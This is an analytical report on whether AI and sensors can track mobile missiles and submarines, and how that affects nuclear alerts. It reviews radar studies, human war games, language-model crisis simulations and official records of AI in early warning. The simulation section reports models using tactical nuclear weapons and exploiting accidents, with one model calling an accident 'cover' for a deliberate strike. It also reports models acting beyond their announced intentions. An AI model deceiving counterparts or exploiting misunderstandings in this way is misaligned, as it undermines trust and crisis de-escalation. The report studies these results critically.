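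Defense One reported in 2021 that the US Air Force had trouble with an experimental program of this kind. The program did well on the type of image it had trained on, which showed a single missile from an oblique angle. When the test images showed several missiles from almost directly above, it was correct about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the 25 percent figure is a poor guide to current systems. The false confidence is more worrying because it is hard to test for without a large set of pictures of a nuclear force dispersing for war, which nobody has.

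A searcher can avoid most of the sorting by tracking a launcher continuously from the moment it leaves its garrison, so that the software has to pick it out from other traffic only when the track breaks. Prediction can help bridge those gaps. The plan for Discoverer II, an American radar satellite programme that Congress ended in 2000, was to project a lost vehicle's position along the road at its last known speed and follow every branch at each junction. Machine learning trained on years of exercises could presumably rank those branches by likelihood. But a state may not rehearse all its deceptions in peacetime, as Fetter and Sankaran point out, so the software could learn habits that crews would drop in a war.

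Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, expects tracking to improve because AI can combine satellite and drone images with phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and reports from insiders, not because of a breakthrough in any single sensor. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on missile proliferation, asked in Inside Science whether anyone could combine so much data very reliably and get the result to the right people in time to act. Outsiders cannot settle this because governments keep these programmes highly secret.

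### What the studies found

Li, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studied a force of about 20 DF-31s, road-mobile missiles that can just reach the continental United States. He assumed that China would have no effective early-warning system. He first supposed that the United States knew where every launcher was when it attacked, and that the launchers were already driving. A missile fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away would give them 14 minutes to get away. Several hundred warheads would then have a strong chance of destroying all 20, and American submarines carried more than 1,600 warheads of one type alone. Driving around would therefore not be enough to protect the missiles, and China would also have to hide their locations from the United States.

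Li then asked whether a proposed network of 21 American radar satellites could follow the launchers between hiding places. Radar works at night and through clouds, and can detect a moving vehicle because motion towards or away from the satellite changes the frequency of the echo. But a satellite would have only about a one-in-four chance of seeing a launcher on a road with buildings or hills beside it, and almost no chance if there were trees on both sides. A launcher driving across the satellite's line of sight would also disappear from the radar for tens of seconds, long enough to be confused with other traffic at a busy junction. Putting a cover on the launcher that reflected less radar would reduce the area each satellite could watch. The United States would need 50 satellites if the cover cut the echo to a fifth, and 200 if it cut the echo to a fiftieth.

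Two of Li's assumptions are out of date, since China now has early-warning satellites and far more than 20 long-range missiles. The larger force would be harder to destroy, but a warning of missiles in flight would still come too late for most launchers in garrison.

*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar conclusion with a more elaborate method. MacDonald designed and simulated networks of radar satellites, estimated how often they would detect launchers, and modelled attacks on a large nuclear force and a smaller one. Tracking the launchers took 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. The other side could defeat such a system with cheap or existing countermeasures. MacDonald therefore thought radar satellites were unlikely to seriously threaten mobile missiles.

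Other scholars think that experts have long underestimated how well states can find an opponent's nuclear forces. Long and Green (2014), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that American intelligence tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles much better than most analysts realised. In the 1950s, the Air Force was already locating targets by interviewing more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, including German scientists and prisoners of war, while many strategists at RAND believed that the United States could not find Soviet air bases. The United States later invested heavily in signals intelligence to track mobile missiles. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is now making nuclear arsenals harder to hide and protect, and recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its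 arsenal.

The two sides disagree partly because they studied different things. Li and MacDonald asked what radar satellites could do, while Long and Green considered every method an intelligence service might use, including intercepted signals and informants. A launcher that is invisible to radar may still be found through its radio transmissions. On the other hand, finding an air base or a noisy submarine is much easier than following a truck through a forest, and an attacker could find most of a force but still not enough of it for a first strike to succeed. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time. The radar studies seem convincing about what the satellites can do, but they cannot rule out that a combination of methods would do better.

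Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled how much of China's force would have survived and been able to retaliate after a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He found that in every case China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. He concluded that China needs very little certainty of retaliation to feel that its deterrent works.

### Cheaper satellites and cheap deception

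The argument that tracking costs too much has weakened since these studies. In 2007, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a military network of 21 radar satellites would cost $66 billion to $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could watch a fairly fast-moving vehicle 67 percent of the time. An additional satellite would have cost about $1 billion. By 2024, according to Fetter and Sankaran, the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 radar satellites that each weighed 85 kilograms and cost $5 million to $10 million. At least four other companies planned similar networks.

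The drop in price is smaller than it looks, because each small satellite can survey only about a hundredth of the area that one of the CBO's large satellites could in the same time. A hundred small satellites would cover as much area as one large one and cost $500 million to $1 billion, not much less than the large one, at least before adjusting for inflation. The main advantage of small satellites is that, with a thousand in orbit, one would pass over a given road far more often, although it could look at only a small area at a time.

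Launching satellites has become a minor expense compared with building them. The Space Shuttle cost about $65,000 per kilogram put into low orbit, while SpaceX's Falcon Heavy costs about $1,500. At that price, launching a thousand 85-kilogram satellites would cost about $130 million, and building them would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Fetter and Sankaran think SpaceX's Starship could lower the launch price to $500 per kilogram, but this would hardly change the total cost.

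Satellites that track moving vehicles are harder to build than those that take still images. Li expected the American system to start operating after 2015. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, report that the United States had still not deployed one and was relying on aircraft, which cannot fly over a rival's territory in peacetime. The Space Force, the National Reconnaissance Office and other agencies had revived the effort, and a prototype was perhaps a year from launch. Radar satellites have probably become cheaper and more numerous since 2024. That would further weaken the cost argument, but trees and hills would still obstruct the satellites' view.

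Deception is also cheap. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile intercontinental missile carried in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite images, an analyst could not have told it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. Generative AI could also help hide radio signals by producing many fake transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could fairly cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one.

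Researchers have also found small changes to an image, invisible to people, that make recognition software misclassify it. The same change often fools different programs, so the side hiding its forces may not need to know which one the searcher uses. Defences against such changes exist, but in 2020 one team defeated 13 of them. A searcher could retrain the software after it failed, but probably wouldn't get a second attempt in a nuclear war.

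### Leaving the garrison

It is easier to detect launchers leaving a garrison than to track them afterward. Because of darkness and cloud, satellite cameras can see the ground only about 30 percent of the time over land, but radar works at any time. Cheap satellites are therefore likely to affect the start of a dispersal before they can track the launchers throughout it.

Fetter and Sankaran warn that visible preparations for an alert could tempt an enemy to attack before the launchers disperse. A leader who expects this has a reason to disperse them sooner, before the crisis is serious enough for the enemy to consider attacking. But Bracken thinks that fully dispersing mobile missiles, which he says no country has ever done, could provoke an attack or lead other countries to alert their own forces.

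Li advised China not to start patrols during a crisis because they might send unintended nuclear signals and the weather might be clear. He suggested occasionally moving a few missiles without their warheads in peacetime and hiding them at new sites. That would reduce the need to disperse missiles in a crisis, although crews would still have to bring the warheads to them. China does not seem to follow this advice completely, since the Federation of American Scientists expects China's mobile missiles to disperse under a nuclear threat.

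### Submarines

A slow, deep submarine gives sensors very little to detect, which is a basic problem for claims that AI will make the oceans transparent. Software can separate a faint signal from noise, but only if the sensors pick up a signal in the first place. Radar satellites might detect the surface waves made by a shallow, fast submarine, but only if their operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves.

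Magnetic sensors can detect a submarine's hull, normally from a few hundred metres away. Fetter and Sankaran imagine a reliable quantum sensor that could detect one from five kilometres, and so cover about 79 square kilometres of ocean. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres while staying within range of Russia, so covering that whole area would take nearly four million sensors. Searching it only once a day would take about 10,000 aerial drones, similar to the number of commercial aircraft in flight at any moment, or 100,000 underwater drones, similar to the number of ships at sea.

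Submarines are easier to find where they have to pass through narrow waters. In the Cold War, Soviet submarines on their way to the Atlantic passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where American microphones on the seabed could detect them. Attack submarines then followed them, sometimes for the whole patrol, and so closely that at least three collided with Soviet submarines in 1970 alone, according to Long and Green.

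China faces a similar problem. Li and Wu cite a 2009 US Navy report that rated China's Type 094 missile submarine as noisier than Soviet submarines of the Cold War. China has since improved the design, and its newest submarine missile has a range of 9,700 kilometres. But from waters near Qingdao, that missile would barely reach the north-western United States. To threaten more of the country, the submarines would have to pass through the chain of islands off China's coast, where the United States and its allies can place sensors. American attack submarines could also wait outside Chinese ports, and AI-controlled vessels could join them. However, Fetter and Sankaran doubt that unmanned underwater vehicles could follow a missile submarine for long without nuclear power, because no other power source would give them the speed and endurance to keep up.

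How much a country gains by sending submarines to sea in a crisis depends on where they have to go. An American submarine becomes much safer soon after it leaves port, but a Chinese one might be followed on its way out, so China's leaders would gain less from sending it. They could keep it in defended waters near the coast or send it out well before a crisis, when fewer anti-submarine forces might be waiting. If they thought those forces could follow every submarine, they would probably rely more on their land-based missiles and feel more pressure to disperse them.

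### What a leader may fear

A leader may reasonably doubt the published calculations, because they rely on public information and a rival would hide its best methods. Even professional strategists underestimated secret intelligence in the 1950s. Long and Green quote Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst, who complained in 1960 that his colleagues were telling Air Force audiences that nobody knew where the Soviet bases were, when the audiences knew this was false. An adviser who tells a leader today that a rival cannot track dispersed launchers could be making the same mistake.

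Li's assessment of the radar threat differs between two of his papers. In 2007, he concluded that the American radar system could not track Chinese missiles continuously if China took simple countermeasures. In 2024, he and Wu warned that much the same design would put the missiles at risk if the United States deployed it successfully, but they did not revisit the countermeasures. Their paper was about long-term pressure on China, and continued American efforts to develop the system may have been enough to support that argument. A Chinese general might also consider those efforts enough reason for concern.

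Political statements also affect these fears, in ways that calculations about trees and radar would not resolve. Glaser and Fetter (2016) report that when American officials would not say whether they accepted that each country could destroy the other, Chinese experts concluded that something must be seriously wrong in the relationship. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) found in translated Chinese sources that this refusal, along with accurate American weapons and missile defences, lay behind discussions of putting Chinese missiles on high alert.

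A leader who doubts that launchers can hide in the field can still have good reason to disperse them. For example, a leader might be sure that an attack would destroy every launcher in garrison and think there is a 30 percent chance that the rival can secretly track them in the field. If the rival can, the launchers are lost either way, but if it can't, most of them survive by dispersing. As long as the leader ignores how the rival might react, dispersal looks better unless the rival is certain to be able to track them. A suspicion that the garrisons are exposed, which is easy to hold after drone attacks on Russian bomber bases, can therefore be enough to send the launchers out.

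China's decades with a small force, however, show that fear does not always lead to an alert. Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, explains that China relied on making a rival unsure that a first strike would completely succeed. He says that in the mid-1970s the United States and the Soviet Union began to credit China with some ability to retaliate, but that Chinese leaders were not confident in their deterrent until the mid-1980s.

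Boasting about tracking can also do harm, even if the tracking does not work. Li warned that if American claims convinced Chinese leaders that their missiles could no longer hide, China might start putting nuclear warheads on them while they moved around. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) suggested that American advances could push China to build a larger force or adopt launch on warning. China has since built many more missiles and the satellites needed for launch on warning, but nobody outside its government knows how much of this was a response to American sensors.

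## Experiments: war games with people and with language models

To study how a new technology might change decisions in a crisis, researchers put volunteers in an imaginary one, change one technology for some of them, and compare what they do. Some researchers have also run simulated crises with large language models, the software behind chatbots, in place of people. These experiments partly make up for a lack of real-world evidence, since governments do not reveal how much a rival's new technology frightens them and historians cannot rerun a crisis with different equipment. But very few of them let players put nuclear forces on alert, so they provide limited evidence about how a leader would decide whether to disperse launchers that are still in garrison.

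### A cyber weapon against the rival's launch orders

One war game did count alerts. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran it for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) with 580 players in 115 teams, at institutions including the US Naval War College and Stanford and in countries including Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 percent of the players were American and more than half were senior professionals, but only 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts.

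Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State". Its rival, "Other State", had equal forces, including nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a disputed border region, declares the region its own and says it will defend it by any means, including nuclear ones. In the second, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams picked their responses from a list of 16 actions and wrote a short plan. They had no live opponent, and their choices in the first scenario did not affect the second.

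The researchers randomly varied two facts about the countries' NC3 systems. Some teams had a cyber tool that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some learned that Other State had such a tool to use against them. Others had both the tool and the vulnerability, and the rest had neither.

| Team's situation | Alerted forces, first scenario | Used a cyber tool on the rival's NC3, second scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
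|---|---|---|---|
| Tool only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Tool and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none, but some wrote one into their plans | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none, but some wrote one into their plans | 0% |

Being vulnerable did not make teams more likely to alert their forces. In the second scenario, 81 percent of all teams ordered an alert, including almost 90 percent of those with the tool. Teams with only the vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

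In these vulnerable teams, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second thought the weakness had led to more nuclear restraint. Some explained that they doubted their weapons would work. Restraint is a sensible response to this weakness, because readying a missile does not help if the launch order cannot reach it. But a leader who thinks satellites have found the launchers might save them by moving them. The game therefore does not show that vulnerability in general reduces the pressure to alert.

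Teams with the tool seem to have alerted their forces because they were planning to attack. Of the 43 teams that described a counterforce campaign in the second scenario, 39 included a cyber attack on the rival's NC3. About half of those 39 combined it with other attacks on the rival's nuclear forces, such as air strikes or special operations. One team planned to alert its own forces to "reduce vulnerability to preemption" and then use the tool. Schneider and colleagues interpret such alerts as preparation for possible retaliation against the team's own attack.

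This route to an alert is missing from the earlier worked example, in which a state disperses its launchers because it fears an attack that it has done nothing to start. In the game, a technology that threatened the other side's forces made its owner bolder, and the owner then had more reason to protect its own forces. A rival who took this alert as preparation for an attack would have been right.

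The difference in alert rates is weak evidence, however. If the four groups were about the same size, 41 percent is 12 teams and 28 percent is eight, and a gap of four teams could easily arise by chance. The result for nuclear attacks is stronger evidence. About nine or ten teams chose a nuclear attack, and all of them had the tool. If the tool made no difference, the chance that nine teams would all have it is about 1 in 500.

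Alerts rose from 33 percent in the first scenario to 81 percent in the second, a far larger difference than the one between the groups. The second scenario added both an invasion and the rival's nuclear mobilisation, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the increase fits Kristensen and McKinzie's expectation that one side's surge would lead the other to ready its own forces. It also suggests that a rival's visible actions may matter more to a cabinet than which technologies the two sides have.

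### Delegating the decision

Vulnerable teams responded to their weakness, but often in ways that satellite images would not show. Many gave lower-level commanders authority to use nuclear weapons, or planned to automate their use. In the first scenario, one team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Under that order, a cyber intrusion that killed nobody could have set off a nuclear strike without any further decision by the cabinet. The team planned to tell Other State about the order in the hope of deterring it.

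These teams were under pressure, but a researcher who counted only their alerts would have concluded that the vulnerability calmed them. Observers could make the same mistake about real states, because a government that has quietly delegated launch authority may leave its launchers in garrison and look relaxed.

Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber tool stronger than a real one would probably be. They reasoned that if even a very powerful tool had no effect, weaker ones could be ruled out. Since it did have an effect, the results may exaggerate what real tools would do. They think such a tool could exist only if a state had built a highly centralised NC3 system with very few backups. Schneider (2026) later argued that centralised command or information-processing nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled networks raise the risk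 of accidental use. A state can therefore reduce the incentive for deliberate escalation by spreading out its network, but the added complexity may make accidental use more likely.

Players also overrated the cyber tool. The briefing described the tool and the vulnerability in nearly identical cautious language, yet players tended to trust the tool and play down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, a little over 30 percent of the teams without a tool included one in their plans anyway. If real cabinets share this confidence, a cyber weapon could make them bolder even if it does not work, just as a tracking system can frighten a rival without working.

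### Threats backed by a machine

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automating nuclear launch makes a threat more convincing. Their reasoning comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because the computer would carry out the threat even if the result were disastrous.

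One experiment surveyed British members of parliament (MPs) and two representative samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries against giving Estonia certain kinds of help. Some were randomly assigned an ambiguous warning, others an explicit nuclear threat under human control, and others an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out.

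Explicit threats, whether automated or human-controlled, worked better than ambiguous ones. They made respondents more willing to give in and more likely to expect nuclear use if NATO crossed the line. The evidence that automation adds anything to an explicit threat is weaker. All three surveys found some sign that automated threats were more credible or more effective than human-controlled ones, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe the results as somewhat inconsistent. Members of the public, but not MPs, thought an automated system was more likely to cause nuclear use by accident.

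A government that believed these results would have a reason to automate, or to appear to automate, to win a confrontation. Supporters of automation also argue that it would guarantee retaliation after a surprise attack. If they are right, automation might reduce the need to disperse launchers early, but it would also create a machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake.

It is harder to predict how the threatened country would ready its own forces. A British prime minister who feared a Russian computer error might want a second submarine at sea, or might keep it in port to avoid triggering the computer. The hypotheses that Schwartz and Horowitz registered in advance were about giving in, military spending and nuclear disarmament, and none concerned this choice.

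The surveys also provide little evidence about automation bias, because respondents judged a rival's machine rather than one advising them. Schwartz and Horowitz, citing Horowitz and Kahn (2024) among others, warn that the next officer in Petrov's position might simply believe the computer. Testing that would require giving people a machine's warning or advice during a crisis and varying its reliability, which neither the surveys nor the cyber war game did. They therefore don't show whether a cabinet would disperse its launchers on an alarm with a 9 percent chance of being real, like the one in the earlier example.

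### Language models as leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used language models instead of human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side wrote an assessment, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

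The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of all choices.

None of the 30 actions raised the readiness of nuclear forces or dispersed them. The closest were "Nuclear Signaling", which meant announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and "Nuclear Posturing", which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. An announcement does not protect the weapons, and moving them forward usually makes them easier to attack. Payne groups "alerts" with these steps when reporting that every game reached the nuclear level, but we cannot infer from this how often a model would have chosen a protective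 alert.

The omission matters most in a scenario called First Strike Fear. Each side read in its briefing that the opponent was positioning strategic forces and might launch within hours, and that whoever struck first would probably survive. A real leader in that position could send out launchers and submarines, but the models could only threaten, attack, negotiate or back down. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of one game. In another, Claude began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions because its intelligence had significant gaps. Three turns later, it wrote in its reasoning that both sides "may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and it chose to de-escalate.

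That is a good description of an unintended signal. The model produced it while playing a leader who had been given a very alarming briefing, but this was only one turn in one game. In a different game, Claude identified the same kind of spiral and then escalated sharply, on the grounds that backing down would look weak.

The games also included accidents, the closest they came to simulating a misread alert. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming more severe than intended, and only the side that took it was told that this was an accident. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games. A model could have told its opponent about the mistake, but some looked for ways to exploit it. In one case, Claude reasoned that an earlier accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. AI advisers that reasoned this way about a real misunderstanding would make it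 harder to clear up.

Announcements were also unreliable. Claude's low-level actions matched its announced intentions 84 percent of the time, but at higher levels, including nuclear ones, its actions went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. An opponent would be unwise to believe such a player if it said its launchers had left their garrisons only for safety.

### What deadlines did

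Some games had a deadline, after which the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 percent of its games without one. It won 75 percent of the games with a deadline but lost every game without one against another model. It ended up in all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed a less extreme choice to the top of the escalation scale.

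The games are only weak evidence of how leaders would act when hypersonic missiles or short warning times leave them less time. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the effect of time cannot be fully separated from the effect of the scenario. The rules also generally gave territory to the side that took the more aggressive action, and a large enough lead won the game outright, so a model that was behind on the last turn had little to gain from restraint.

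The same rule probably explains some of the refusal to make concessions, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming". A player who conceded would have lost ground that turn and moved closer to defeat. Real leaders sometimes gain from stepping back, as Kennedy and Khrushchev both did in 1962, because the alternative is a war that neither wants. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn.

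### A benchmark with no option for an alert

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of a game. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight American and Chinese language models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, each model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and had five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack.

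The models recommended nuclear attack in fewer than 2 percent of escalation responses. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, from about 8 percent for ERNIE and 9 percent for Llama to 22 percent for GLM. Averaged across the models, 31 percent of responses recommended a nuclear threat or attack when the state being advised was North Korea, compared with 20 percent for Pakistan, 12 percent for China, 11 percent for India and just under 10 percent for the United States.

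Some of this may reflect real differences in doctrine, such as India's no-first-use pledge. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its no-first-use pledge. But Jensen and colleagues cannot tell how much comes from doctrine and how much from how the models' training text describes these countries. The scenarios also did not describe each state's forces, such as how many of its warheads were in storage. A model could have learned these details in training, but the test did not vary them.

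Raising readiness and dispersing forces were again missing from the options. This is partly because Jensen and colleagues adapted their options from a dataset of international disputes that ranks hostile acts as threats, displays of force, uses of force and war. The dataset counts a nuclear alert as a display of force, and the benchmark kept threats and uses of force but dropped displays of force.

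In one of their scenarios, a rival's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear capacity, and the model has to recommend one of five responses: do nothing, threaten heavier conventional strikes, launch a conventional offensive, threaten nuclear use or launch a nuclear first strike. The list doesn't include moving the surviving half somewhere safer, which most military staffs would presumably want to do before any of these. Advising the United States against China, Gemini recommended the nuclear threat.

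Jensen and colleagues ran a follow-up test that gives a slight indication of what models suggest when they are not limited to the listed options. They repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" added and asked for an alternative. The models chose it 40 times across the benchmark's four subjects, including 12 times on escalation questions. Only one of the 40 alternatives had any nuclear element, so the models hardly ever proposed alerts on their own. More often they combined listed options or attached conditions to them. However, the sample covered only eight escalation scenarios, and the follow-up did not ask about alerts directly.

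The models' answers also varied when a prompt was repeated. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Given these results, a leader could get the contradictory advice that worries Durkalec and colleagues even if every agency used the same model.

### How far to trust the results

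No real cities were at risk in these games, and teams that alerted their forces did not have to worry about tired pilots or collisions between armed bombers. This probably made alerts too easy to order. Brezhnev chose not to answer the American alert of 1973, while 81 percent of the teams in the cyber game alerted their forces once the rival had mobilised and invaded. The lack of real consequences affects every group of players, so it distorts comparisons between groups less than the overall alert rate. The players also do not seem to have treated nuclear war lightly. One player acting as head of state reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

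Role-playing is also a poor guide to policy because the players are not the people who would decide. The MPs are the closest to real decision-makers, but they gave quick private opinions in a survey, without the advisers and arguments of a cabinet meeting. The war game included such arguments but had fewer people with relevant experience. Having former ministers and commanders play in teams would help, although there are few of them.

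With language models, the design of the test can matter more than the model, so a figure from one study can make the same model look reckless or very safe. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. In Payne's games, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 percent of games. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. A game lasted about 16 turns on average, so at the benchmark's rate it would have used nuclear weapons in about one game in 600. An escalating opponent and the rewards for escalation presumably account for most of the difference.

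Smaller changes in wording had less effect. In the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Jensen and colleagues also shuffled the order of the options and repeated every question. Payne ran only 21 games, too few to separate a model's tendencies from chance, especially since answers in the benchmark varied so much between identical runs.

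Newer models have already replaced those in both studies, as Payne predicted, so the exact percentages are of little lasting use. The finding that models differ from each other, and that a model's behaviour in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another, may last longer. A military that wants to use a model for decision support would have to test that specific model with the instructions and documents it will have in use, and test it again after each update.

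A more basic problem is that models' behavior may be no guide to people's. In 2024, Lamparth and co-authors compared models directly with national-security experts in a war game about a US-China crisis. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The game had no nuclear options, as Jensen and colleagues point out, so it provides no comparison of the two groups' views on alerts. For now, the model studies are best read as evidence about the advice a leader might receive, and the studies of people as evidence about how the leader might respond to it.

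### The missing experiment

These experiments offer one relevant finding about alerts, from a small sample: a cyber tool against a rival's NC3 may make its owner more likely to order an alert. They give no evidence on dispersal. Schneider and colleagues report nuclear alerts as a single action, without separating a quiet change in crew readiness from launchers driving out of their garrisons. None of the studies varied how well a rival could find launchers, how reliable a warning was, or how quickly an attack could arrive.

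A direct test would give each team a force with its launchers in garrison and vary one of these technologies at a time. The team could wait, raise readiness quietly, disperse some or all of the launchers, or adopt launch on warning, and the researchers would record what it did and when. Some teams would always have an armed submarine at sea, like Britain, and others would have all their warheads in storage, like Pakistan. A rival team would see only what its satellites could photograph and would have to decide what the movement meant. Giving some teams an AI adviser of known reliability would test automation bias in the same game.

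The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as small as that between 28 and 41 percent. With four groups and five players per team, that is about 4,000 people, roughly seven times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited over two years. About 40 teams per group would be enough to detect a larger effect, such as a technology raising the share of teams that disperse their forces from 30 to 60 percent.

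## Official records: AI in warning, communications and decision support

Governments keep most details of nuclear warning and command secret, which makes it hard to establish what technology their leaders have. The United States publishes far more than Russia or China, so the public record is mostly about American systems.

### What is in service and what is planned

Computers have sorted warnings of nuclear attack since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes early American radars that automatically filtered cluttered echoes, and 1970s satellites that used heat signatures to tell missile plumes from the background. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's early-warning systems as still semi-automated. Software detects and tracks possible launches, and people interpret the results.

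In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force. To reduce false tracks, the software would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was a missile. Agahi says it could help if it succeeds, which is not evidence that such software is in service.

The most detailed public plan is the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for bids that closed on September 24, 2026. The Pentagon wants software that merges satellite images, radar data, live video and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated account of missile and space threats. New data should reach the screen within five seconds, and preferably two. Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go either to an analyst or straight into an automated process. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify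 space and missile threats*, reported this as a missile defence project for operators who must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. The published description does not present it as part of NC3, though Agahi discusses it as an example of how AI could contribute to nuclear early warning.

Experts disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command. Shanahan is a retired American general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing intelligence images with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. But six months earlier General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, had told the Senate that there were opportunities to move towards adopting AI in "the nuclear systems architecture". Cotton's statement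 describes an ambition more than a programme, but it does suggest some intent. Shanahan quotes other parts of the testimony but omits this statement. Hays seems closer to the record in saying that Strategic Command is exploring AI, and that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to use it at the critical decision points of NC3.

Two sources from September 2026 go further. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes AI as already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to integrate AI tools into nuclear command and control. Kimball does not name any system in which this has happened, so the claim is weak evidence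 that AI is in use in nuclear command and control.

| Use of AI in the United States | Status | Possible effect on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing images and other conventional intelligence | In service | Could show that a rival's forces are moving, or wrongly suggest it |
| Reducing false missile tracks | In development in 2024 | Fewer mistaken alerts |
| Merging missile and space data into scored alerts | Planned in 2026 | Faster warning, but doubts may be harder to see |
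| Repairing or bypassing broken communication links | Research | Less fear of losing contact |
| Modelling how a rival would react | Suggested by analysts | Could recommend waiting or dispersing |
| Deciding to launch | Excluded by official policy | None directly |

Russia's best-known automated command system, Perimeter, is much older than modern AI. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how the Soviet Union built it in the 1980s to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the General Staff, a few officers in a bunker would decide whether to launch. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to launch on warning, because retaliation no longer depends on the leader surviving. But switching it on is itself a kind of alert, and satellites could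 not photograph it.

There is no good public evidence that Russia has added AI to Perimeter or its early-warning network, or that China has added it to its new warning satellites and radars. Hays expects both countries to build increasingly sophisticated AI into their NC3 systems, which is a reasonable but unproven assumption for American planners.

### From sensor to leader

An American infrared satellite can detect the heat of a missile launched from another continent within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain should pick it up later in the flight. American practice is to base a warning on at least two independent kinds of sensor. Duty officers assess the data in a first conference call. If the signs of an attack become firmer, a second call brings in the president, the defence secretary, Strategic Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs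 of Staff. All of this has to fit into 15 to 30 minutes for a missile from another continent, and into a few minutes for one from a nearby submarine.

AI would save little time at the start of this process. If merging the sensor data now takes a minute and new software does it in five seconds, the president gains 55 seconds. Greater certainty would help more. Hays thinks clearer warning data could leave time for longer conferences among more people, because they would spend less of the call arguing about whether the missiles exist. Agahi adds that AI could recognise when a faulty sensor has caused a warning, which might have exposed the false alarms of 1980 sooner.

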